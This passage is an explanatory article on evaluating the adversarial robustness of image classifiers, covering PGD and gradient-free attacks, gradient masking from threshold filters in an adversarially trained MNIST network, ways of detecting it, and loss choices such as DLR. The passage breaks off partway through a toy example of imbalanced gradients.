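# Detecting false robustness: gradient-free and gradient-based attacks on models whose loss has sharp steps

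## What a robustness evaluation measures and how it can be wrong

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly to cause a mistake. The field developed around image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the model's answer. From 2013 onwards, researchers showed that networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary pictures would mislabel the same pictures after changes that a person could hardly see. Researchers then proposed many defences, which they usually tested by attacking the defended model and counting the images it still got right. That count has often been wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to such tests, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers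 soon find that the evaluations of most proposed defences are incorrect or incomplete.

Much of the evidence comes from two small datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and is much harder than MNIST.

### What the attacker may do

An evaluation needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers have long followed. Limiting the attacker's computing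 time makes little sense, because a model is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

The permitted changes are usually all those up to a certain size ε, called the budget. An adversarial example is then an input that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of a natural input. This definition makes sense only if changes this small do not change the true label.

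Four measures of distance, called norms, are common. For example, an attack might brighten one pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 and darken another by 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, here 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, here 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

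If all 784 pixels shift by 0.3 instead, the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ values become 784, 235.2, 8.4 and 0.3. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, allows this second change, which alters the whole picture, but rules out the first, which few people would notice. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 does the reverse. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. For CIFAR-10, the common setting is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, again with pixel values from 0 to 1. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses it.

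Real attackers don't have to respect any of these norms. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but defend the norms because they make robustness claims precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under a small norm-bounded change will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Once the budget is fixed, there is an exact definition of what an evaluation tries to measure. Write f for the model, y for the true label of x, D for the chosen distance and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's score for the true label falls. The quantity of interest is

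average over (x, y) of: max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines both attack and defence in terms of this worst-case loss. The attacker tries to find the maximum loss, and the defender trains the network to make that maximum small. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average worst-case loss is the share of inputs on which the attacker can succeed, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

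Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Even an attacker who could only move each MNIST pixel up or down by exactly ε would have 2^784 images to try. Evaluators instead run a search and keep the worst input it finds. If the search succeeds, the model is not robust on that image. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it, and the result alone does not show which. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an upper bound that a stronger attack tightens. Mathematical proofs of robustness give lower bounds, though only for the particular inputs they cover.

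In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.2% after 40 search steps from a single starting point and 91.8% after 100. With 20 starting points, it was 90.4% after 40 steps from each and 89.3% after 100. Since the network was the same throughout, nearly four points of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first search.

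*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack reaches. Ordinary test error scatters around the true value, so more test images make it more accurate, but they don't reduce obscurity, because a weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss on every image. One defence that cleaned up images before classifying them had 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, under the attack first used to test it, and 0% under a better one.

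A poor search is only one of the ways to miss. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, separate three sources of error:

- The permitted set may be too small: an attacker can make changes, such as a slight rotation, that look harmless and lie outside the budget.
- The loss may be a bad guide to misclassification. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each. The answer is right, yet the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the true label's probability) is 0.92. At another point the true label gets 0.45 and one rival 0.55. The answer is now wrong, and the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises this loss prefers the first point and fails.
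- The search may not reach the maximum of the loss even where that maximum is an adversarial example.

### How a gradient-based attack searches

The standard search relies on the gradient: the list of derivatives that gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training software computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction of its signs. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Write g for the gradient at the current image x(t), α for the step size and Π for the pull back. The update for the ℓ∞ norm is

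x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(g) )

and for the ℓ2 norm

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · g / ‖g‖₂ ).

For ℓ∞, the projection clips the total change in each pixel to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer than that. Implementations also keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

The two steps differ because the budgets do. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents each step as the steepest direction under its norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker loses nothing by changing every pixel by the full amount. An ℓ2 budget is shared across pixels, so the attacker does best by making larger changes to the pixels that matter more. Suppose the gradient on two pixels is 0.004 and −0.003 and α is 0.01. The ℓ∞ step changes them by 0.01 and −0.01, and the ℓ2 step by 0.008 and −0.006. In exact arithmetic,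 a gradient a million times smaller would produce the same two steps, so a small gradient does not by itself stop either attack. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ℓ∞ attack does not move, because the sign of zero is zero, and the ℓ2 formula divides by zero.

PGD can also climb to a minor peak in the loss and stop there. Evaluators therefore start it from several random points inside the budget and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. The number of steps they use varies widely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports accuracy after 20 steps with three restarts, while Doldo and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation of 1,000 steps or more. Short runs look sufficient on the undefended ImageNet network they measured, where the median image was broken after three steps, but some images on defended networks took thousands of steps to break.

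Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand every attack that uses only gradients. They added that isolated peaks with much higher loss might still exist where gradient methods would rarely find them. An evaluator who relies on PGD alone assumes that the model has no such peaks.

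### Attacks that need less than the gradient

Other attacks don't use the model's gradient. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) groups them by the information they do use. Score-based attacks use the model's numerical outputs, typically estimating the gradient from how those outputs change when the input changes slightly. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. The Boundary Attack, introduced in the same paper, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. Transfer attacks compute their examples on a substitute model that the attacker can inspect fully, then try them on the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, still uses these three categories.

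Each family of attacks can fail for different reasons. Gradient-based attacks fail when the model contains operations without a usable derivative. Score-based attacks estimate slopes poorly when the model contains randomness or when the loss around each input is flat with sharp edges. Transfer attacks depend on the substitute model resembling the target, and a defender can train against them. Decision-based attacks need far more queries, but Brendel and colleagues expected them to be the hardest to block by accident because they use only the model's final decision.

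### When the gradient leads nowhere

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients do not lead an attack to them. The term comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), who described defences that leave a model without "useful gradients" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* and showed that these defences give little protection. They trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10% of images when they applied it directly to the network, and on 39% when they generated the examples on a substitute model and then used them against the network. The direct attack therefore missed many adversarial examples, even though it used more information about the network.

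Networks can acquire masked gradients in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, concentrated on defences whose very design produces them, and called the result obfuscated gradients. They distinguished three kinds:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), and a small change of the pixel usually changes nothing in the row. A threshold filter, which outputs zero until its input passes a fixed value, has the same effect.
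- *Stochastic gradients* arise when the defence randomises the network or the input, so that a gradient computed for one random draw misleads for the next.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs the image repeatedly through a second network. The derivative shrinks towards zero or grows out of control on the way back.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one partially by repairing or bypassing the broken gradients, while staying within each defence's own threat model.

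| Defence | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Dataset | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (cropping, compression, patching) | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
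| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

The new attacks only partly defeated Defense-GAN. The two remaining defences both trained the network on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not undercut their published claims. The better of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding combined with that same training had reported 80%, but Athalye and colleagues brought it down to 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust than the training alone. The seven cases out of nine show that careful authors and reviewers can miss the effect, but they don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the sample came from one conference and left out defences with proofs. Showing that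 a defence works is also harder than refuting it, because it requires ruling out every possible attack, while one working attack is enough to refute it.

Masking can occur in models that were never meant to include a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks that read marks on voting ballots, because the models were so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the derivative to zero. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, still lists masking as an open problem and finds no single procedure that covers every type of system. A masked gradient can lose nearly all its useful information. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the defence compresses and restores an image before classification, and an attack that used random noise in place of the defence's gradient did about as well as one that used the gradient itself.

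## How a step in the loss hides adversarial examples from the gradient

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3. PGD appears to measure this network's ℓ∞ robustness well, but it greatly overstates the network's robustness in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, where the network masks its gradient. The network is small enough that Tramèr and Boneh (2019) could find the cause by reading its weights, as they report in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

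### Three filters that switch on at a threshold

The network starts with a convolutional layer of 32 filters. Each filter slides over the image, multiplies the pixels in a small patch by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network used only three of the 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight.

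A filter with one weight w and bias c takes one pixel x at a time and outputs ReLU(wx + c), which equals ReLU(w(x − t)) with t = −c/w. It acts as a threshold filter, because its output stays at zero until the pixel passes t and then rises linearly with slope w. According to Tramèr and Boneh, the first two of the three filters have a threshold of 0.3 and slopes of about 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of 0.7 and a slope of about 0.86.

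Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, had read the same three weights from this network. They also looked at a second network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained the same way from a different random initialisation. It too had three single-weight filters, with weights 1.26, 0.80 and 0.52, so the pattern was not specific to one training run.

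These slopes and thresholds give the following outputs:

| Pixel value | 0.6(x − 0.3) filter | 1.34(x − 0.3) filter | 0.86(x − 0.7) filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.536 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.42 | 0.938 | 0.258 |

When a pixel is below 0.3, it affects the network only through the 29 filters whose weights are very small. Above 0.3, two of the three large filters also respond, and their output is much larger than that of the small ones. Above 0.7, all three large filters respond.

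By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel is a sum over filters. Each term multiplies how fast the loss changes with the filter's output by how fast that output changes with the pixel. Suppose the loss rises by 5 for each unit of output from the second filter. At a pixel value of 0.35, that filter contributes 5 × 1.34 = 6.7 to the derivative. At a darker value of 0.29, it contributes 5 × 0 = 0, however strongly the loss depends on its output.

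### Why the ℓ∞ attack works on a smooth loss

MNIST images are almost black and white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can move a black pixel anywhere from 0 to 0.3 and a white pixel anywhere from 0.7 to 1. Neither range crosses a threshold, so the large filters stay off for black pixels and on for white ones. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that the attack works on a smooth, though flat, loss, which gradient steps can follow. Most of the useful slope comes from the white pixels. Dimming one from 1 to 0.7 lowers the three outputs from 0.42 to 0.24, from 0.938 to 0.536 and from 0.258 to 0, and the slope of each stays constant throughout.

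Grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes, are the exception. A pixel at 0.2 can rise to 0.5 and switch two filters on. The ℓ∞ attack works better on these pixels than the other attacks because it starts from a random point that moves each pixel up or down by up to 0.3. If the starting points are uniform, a third of them already lift this pixel past the threshold, where the gradient is informative. A few restarts are therefore enough to try both sides of the threshold.

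Li and colleagues had earlier attributed the weakness of gradient-based attacks on this network to gradients much smaller than those of an ordinary network. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would also hamper the ℓ∞ attack, which seems to work. PGD's steps also don't depend on the gradient's overall size. The attacks are weak because the gradient is missing on the pixels that matter.

### Why the gradient fails ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks

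An ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker change a few pixels by a lot. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The figures below are calculated from those budgets and the thresholds, not taken from their paper. Raising n black pixels to a value h is a change of h√n in ℓ2, so the attack can raise up to 4/h² pixels. In ℓ1 the change is nh, so it can raise up to 10/h.

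| Use of the budget | ℓ2 budget of 2 | ℓ1 budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels lifted to 0.35 | 32 | 28 |
| Black pixels lifted to 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Change per pixel if all 784 share equally | 0.07 | 0.013 |

Both attacks can therefore activate the large filters at several places in the background if they concentrate the budget. With ℓ2, they can push at most 44 pixels past the 0.3 threshold. Pixels just above the threshold have little effect, because the filters' output starts from zero there. If the damage grows with the total output of the second filter, the best ℓ2 choice is about 11 pixels at 0.6, which give a total of 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the 32 pixels at 0.35 and 3.8 for the four white pixels.

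PGD has no way to find those 11 pixels. On a black background the large filters are off and their slopes are zero, so, as Tramèr and Boneh put it, a gradient-based attack has no information about where to concentrate its budget. PGD still gets some gradient from white and light grey pixels, where filters are on, and the 29 small filters may add a faint slope everywhere.

The ℓ2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its derivative. If 100 stroke pixels have a derivative of 0.01 each and 600 background pixels have 0.0001 each, a step of length 2 changes each stroke pixel by 0.2 and each background pixel by 0.002. The background stays far below 0.3 after any number of such steps. The attack therefore fades existing strokes and rarely draws new ones. Fading is enough to cause an error on some images, so PGD doesn't fail completely on this network.

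The faint slope in the background can also steer the attack the wrong way, because it reflects only the effect of the small filters, which the large ones override once a pixel's value passes 0.3. A pixel may therefore have a negative derivative, so the attack keeps it black, even though turning it fully white would cause a misclassification.

The ℓ1 attack shows the same difficulty more clearly. Its steepest step puts the whole change on the one pixel with the largest derivative. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses steps of size 0.8 on MNIST, enough to carry a single black pixel far past the threshold. But the largest derivative lies on a stroke, so the step changes a stroke pixel instead of a black one. In practice, the paper's attack divides each step among 5 to 20 pixels to save time, which leaves 0.04 to 0.16 for each.

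Random restarts help against ℓ∞ but do very little here. A random change of ℓ2 length 2 spreads over all 784 pixels, so each pixel's change is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2/√784, or 0.07. A black pixel needs a change of 4.2 standard deviations to reach the threshold of 0.3, which happens about once in 75,000 draws. Even if all 784 pixels were black, only about one start in a hundred would push any pixel past the threshold, and about one in 20,000 would push two. With 40 restarts, roughly a third of images would get one start with one pixel past the threshold. PGD can then brighten that pixel if doing so raises the loss, but the pixel is random, and an effective attack may need ten in the right places. For an ℓ1 budget of 10, with starts drawn evenly from the surface of the permitted set, fewer than one start in ten million pushes any pixel past the threshold.

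A larger budget doesn't quickly solve this, because an ℓ2 change spread evenly over the image reaches 0.3 on every pixel only at a length of 8.4. In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues took the network's good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with budgets up to 4.5 as significant resistance. Those budgets are all below 8.4, so PGD could have given them that impression whether or not the resistance was real.

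### Steep rises and true jumps

The output of a threshold filter is continuous. It is close to zero just past 0.3 and grows steadily from there. The loss looks like a step because the output is flat before the threshold and amplified after it. Mądry and colleagues found that the weights in the second layer had a much wider range than in an ordinary network. Past the threshold, the derivative exists and is correct, so an ordinary gradient-based attack can use it if something else first moves the right pixels across.

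Other models contain true jumps. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested two classifiers that first binarise the image, setting each pixel to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. The derivative of this operation is zero on both sides of 0.5 and undefined at 0.5, so no starting point gives a useful gradient. To run gradient-based attacks, Schott and colleagues had to replace the derivative with a surrogate gradient.

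A jump also changes how large a perturbation an attack needs. A black pixel raised to exactly 0.5 has the same effect as a white one, so raising it further only enlarges the perturbation. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2 can therefore make 16 black pixels act as white, compared with four if each had to be raised to 1. Schott and colleagues used this to shrink the perturbations in their adversarial examples after finding them. They reset every changed pixel to either its original value or 0.5, which left the model's decision unchanged.

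Several other common operations jump:

- Rounding pixels to a few levels turns the loss into a staircase, with zero slope on every stair.
- Spiking neural networks pass on pulses in place of continuous values. A neuron fires when its accumulated input reaches a threshold and otherwise outputs nothing.
- Top-k selection keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. Between jumps the derivative is correct and usually not zero, but a tiny change can alter which outputs survive, and the old derivative then no longer applies.

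A finer grid distinguishes a steep but continuous rise in the loss from a jump. If we repeatedly halve the distance between two inputs on either side of the step, the difference in loss shrinks towards zero for a continuous rise but stays the same size for a jump. For the 1.34 filter, moving a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 changes the output by 0.0134, and moving it from 0.300 to 0.301 changes it by 0.00134. For a binarised pixel, moving from just below 0.5 to 0.5 changes the output by 1, however small the move.

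### Why training produces such filters

The three filters emerged from training rather than by design, and they are a good solution against ℓ∞ attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simplified problem in which every coordinate of an input is −1 or +1. Replacing each coordinate by its sign undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, because such a change cannot move a coordinate across zero. They proved that, if the classes are distinct enough, a classifier with this thresholding step can learn from a single example and, with high probability, have at most 1% error under attack. Linear classifiers need far more examples to become robust on the same data.

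They then replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed threshold filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). With a budget of ε = 0.3, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, the values that training had found. The fixed filters greatly reduced the number of examples the network needed for robust training. With a budget of 0.1, even ordinary training with these filters gave nearly the best robustness then known. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take all values, the filters made no noticeable difference.

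Mądry and colleagues tried to do without adversarial training by building the features of their trained network into a new one by hand, but a simple PGD attack fooled the new network on every test image. When Tramèr and colleagues binarised the input of an ordinarily trained network, however, they measured at most 11.4% error under an iterative gradient-based attack, about as low as the adversarially trained network's error.

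The three results are compatible given what each design leaves exposed. Threshold filters protect black pixels completely but still respond to changes in white pixels. At a budget of 0.3, dimming the strokes cuts two of the outputs by 43% and the third to zero. Later layers that weren't trained on such changes can't be expected to tolerate them, so the hand-built network's failure is unsurprising. A budget of 0.1 causes much smaller changes in the main filter. Binarisation also removes the variation on white pixels, leaving only the grey pixels exposed, which make up about 6% of the image (47 pixels). The 11.4% figure needs some caution because it comes from a gradient-based attack on a model with true jumps. The small number of grey pixels is better evidence that the robustness is largely real.

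The filters thus reduce the training loss by making the network more robust in the ℓ∞ norm, and the masking in other norms is a side effect. But adversarial training can also reward masking directly. It is meant to minimise the worst loss within the budget, but it actually minimises the loss at the point that the attack finds. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust, or by changing its loss surface so that the attack misses the points with high loss. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and show that it occurs when the training attack takes a single gradient step. On several MNIST networks, that attack reached between 17% and 49% of the loss that a strong iterative attack could reach before adversarial training. Training weakened the attack, which then reached only between 0% and 16%.

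Many researchers thought that training against a stronger attack such as PGD would prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh found evidence that this does not always work. Their network trained against ℓ∞ attacks masked its gradients, and so withstood ℓ2 PGD better than a network trained against ℓ2 PGD. The ℓ2-trained network could therefore have lowered its training loss by learning threshold filters. Instead, it reached a minimum with a higher loss and was more robust to other ℓ2 attacks, although nothing in the training objective favoured that minimum. Networks trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at once did learn the filters and masked their ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradients.

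A loss can also hide adversarial examples from the gradient without having steps. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) plots the gradient of a network trained against PGD on two-dimensional data. The gradients were small but correct at the data points, and bent away just beside them. The network resisted PGD, but attacks that didn't depend on the size of the gradient did better. The example shows that PGD training can overfit to PGD, but because the data have only two dimensions, it doesn't show how often this happens in image models.

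### Looking for steps before the main attacks

An evaluator with access to the model can easily look for steps, starting with the code and the first layer. Rounding, binarisation, spikes and top-k selection are visible in the source code. For learned filters, the evaluator can list the total size of each filter's weights and the share that comes from the largest one. If a single weight dominates a filter, the evaluator can compute the filter's threshold, −c/w, and compare it with the perturbation budget. Thresholds near ε and 1 − ε on near-binary data match the pattern seen on MNIST. Such thresholds are a reason to test further, but they do not establish false robustness, since the same filters give real protection in the ℓ∞ norm. A model without them may still have a step, because one can arise in a deeper layer or from several filters together.

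The next check is to compute the gradient on a few hundred test images, count the pixels whose derivative is exactly or nearly zero, map where they lie, and compare the results with those from an ordinary network of the same design. Zeros in the background but not on the strokes suggest threshold filters. Zeros across the whole image suggest a jump at the input or a loss that has rounded to zero, as in the ballot-reading networks described in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. Some zeros are harmless, because the MNIST network follows each convolutional layer with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of four neighbouring outputs. Most pixels under a single-weight filter can therefore have a zero derivative even when the filter is on.

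One way to find the step is to raise a background pixel from 0 to 1 in small increments, recording the loss and its derivative at each value. If the derivative is zero at first and becomes nonzero from some value onward, the step is a threshold filter or something like it. If the loss changes while the derivative remains zero, the step is a jump. A single pixel may have too little effect to detect, so the sweep is worth repeating with a group of pixels or the whole image. Galloway and colleagues added the same constant to every pixel, which needs no gradient, and found the adversarially trained MNIST network more sensitive to this than an undefended one. Offsets above 0.3 lie outside the network's ℓ∞ threat model, so the sweep shows where a step is but does not count as a successful attack.

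Masking can occur even when the gradient looks normal. In one ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, adversarial training made the gradient less useful for an attack. The gradient's average length was still greater than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so counting zero gradients would not have detected the masking.

A plot of the loss can catch such cases, though it requires a short run of two attacks on a few images. Tramèr and Boneh took an image x and computed one change with PGD, r₁, and another with a gradient-free attack, r₂. They then plotted the loss over the plane that the two span, at the points

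x + a · r₁ + b · r₂,

with a and b each running from 0 to the budget. They did this once for ℓ1 and once for ℓ2. In both plots the loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attack had found an adversarial example in a direction at right angles to the one PGD had explored.

The plot is most informative when the gradient-free attack has succeeded and PGD has failed. If the loss is flat around x and then jumps along r₂, a step has hidden the example. If the loss rises smoothly along r₂ from the start, PGD had a usable gradient and probably failed because of a poor step size, too few steps or an unsuitable loss. If neither attack has succeeded, a flat plot shows only that these two directions are harmless, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions.

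Part of the plotted square lies outside the budget. If r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular and have ℓ2 length 1, the far corner is at a distance of √2 times the budget, or 2.8 for a budget of 2, and only points with a² + b² ≤ 4 count. For ℓ1, points with a + b ≤ 10 are always inside. The plot's scale also matters. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier made a similar plot for an ImageNet network, using the network's own gradient as one direction and a second network's gradient as the other. The misleading bend in the loss was so close to the image that they needed an enlarged plot to show it. On a coarse grid, a narrow feature can look like a jump, so it is worth plotting any apparent step again with finer spacing.

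## Giving gradient-based attacks a fair chance on models with steps

PGD can fail on a vulnerable model for reasons unrelated to steps in the loss. The run may be too short, the step size may be wrong, or the loss may have rounded to zero. These faults are easy to fix, so evaluators should rule them out before replacing derivatives inside the model, which takes more work and can introduce new faults.

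### Step size, number of steps and restarts

PGD must be able to move far enough to cross the permitted set. Under ℓ∞, a pixel that starts at −ε has to travel 2ε to reach the opposite side, so the step size multiplied by the number of steps should be at least 2ε, and preferably several times that. One test in *Busting the Paper Ballot* used 20 steps of 0.00155 and a budget ε of 0.031. These steps total exactly ε, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if its derivative never changed sign. That was enough to count zero gradients, which was the test's purpose, but it would be too little to measure robustness.

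No fixed step size is ideal, because an attack needs long steps to cross flat stretches and short ones to settle on a peak. Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD, adjusts the size during the run. It explores first, then shortens its steps whenever the loss has not been rising fast enough, and it repeats part of the previous move as momentum. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) ran both attacks on spiking networks for 40 steps, with the same budget and surrogate gradient. On one adversarially trained network, PGD succeeded on 38.0% of CIFAR-10 images and Auto-PGD on 55.4%. On another, the figures were 47.9% and 73.0%. In one CIFAR-100 test, however, PGD was ahead by a point. A staircase-like loss stays constant until a value crosses a threshold, so Auto-PGD may shorten its steps just when longer ones would help. A few extra runs with a large fixed step guard against this and take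 little compute.

The right number of attack iterations depends on the model. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as each attack needed to converge. An evaluator can keep doubling the number until the count of broken images stops rising.

Restarts can vary the target label as well as the random starting point. Some attacks aim at a different wrong label each time, which sends the search in a new direction even when the starting points are close together.

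### When the loss rounds to zero

Cross-entropy can become exactly zero in a computer although its true value is positive. A classifier's raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With two classes, let m be the margin, the true label's logit minus the other one, and let p be the probability of the wrong label. Then

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient of the loss = p × gradient of (−m), with p = 1 / (1 + e^m).

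Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits. Once m exceeds about 17, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives 1, and the computed loss is zero. The gradient stays nonzero at larger margins, because 32-bit numbers can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸ without losing precision. It becomes zero when p rounds to zero, at a margin of roughly 90 to 100.

| Margin m | Probability p of the wrong label | Computed loss | Computed gradient |
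|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | Usable |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | Usable |
| 36.6 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 | Usable |
| 97.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³, rounded to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show similar-looking pen marks from the ballot study. The mark with logits of 49.2 and −48.6 produced a zero gradient, but the one with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 did not.

An ℓ∞ step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still works in the third row. Auto-PGD may not, because it sets its step size from loss values that are all zero. An ℓ2 attack can also fail early, because the software squares the gradient's entries to find its length, and the square of 10⁻²⁵ is too small for a 32-bit number.

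A margin loss avoids the problem by dropping the factor p. Its gradient is that of −m, which stays at a normal size however confident the model is. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, also divides by the spread of the logits:

DLR = −(true label's logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 10, 6 and 1, where the first class is correct, the loss is −4/9. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so inflating the scores alone cannot weaken the attack. The formula needs at least three classes. A ballot reader has only two, marked and blank, so the ballot study used only the numerator.

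Changing the loss made a large difference for one of the study's networks, a ResNet-20 trained partly on ambiguous marks. Its measured robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack was failing. Measured accuracy was still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the whole image. It was 0% at every budget tested when the attack used the two-class DLR loss.

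The same network design trained only on clear marks instead kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under both cross-entropy and DLR. The two losses gave different results only at larger budgets, such as 64/255, where accuracy was 100% under cross-entropy and 50% under DLR. A zero gradient therefore shows that the attack is broken, but not that the model is weak at the budget of interest.

DLR isn't better on every model. On a VGG-16 network, attacks using cross-entropy gave slightly lower accuracy than those using DLR at two budgets (49.2% against 49.5%, and 2.0% against 2.3%). It makes sense to attack with both losses and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds. Random starts are a less reliable fix because, according to the study, zero gradients can return after the first step. Computing in 64-bit precision would raise the limit on the margin to about 700, though the study did not test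 this.

### Imbalanced gradients

A margin loss can send an attack in the wrong direction even when every derivative is correct and far from zero. The loss has two terms, the largest wrong logit and minus the true logit, and the attack follows the sum of their gradients. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where this direction is the wrong one.

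Their toy example has a single input, x = 0, which the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and 2. Suppose that at the start the wrong logit has a slope of −1 and the negative of the true logit has a slope of 3. The slopes add up to 2, so the attack moves right and ends at x = 2, where the answer is still correct. The adversarial example is on the left, in the direction that raises the wrong logit.

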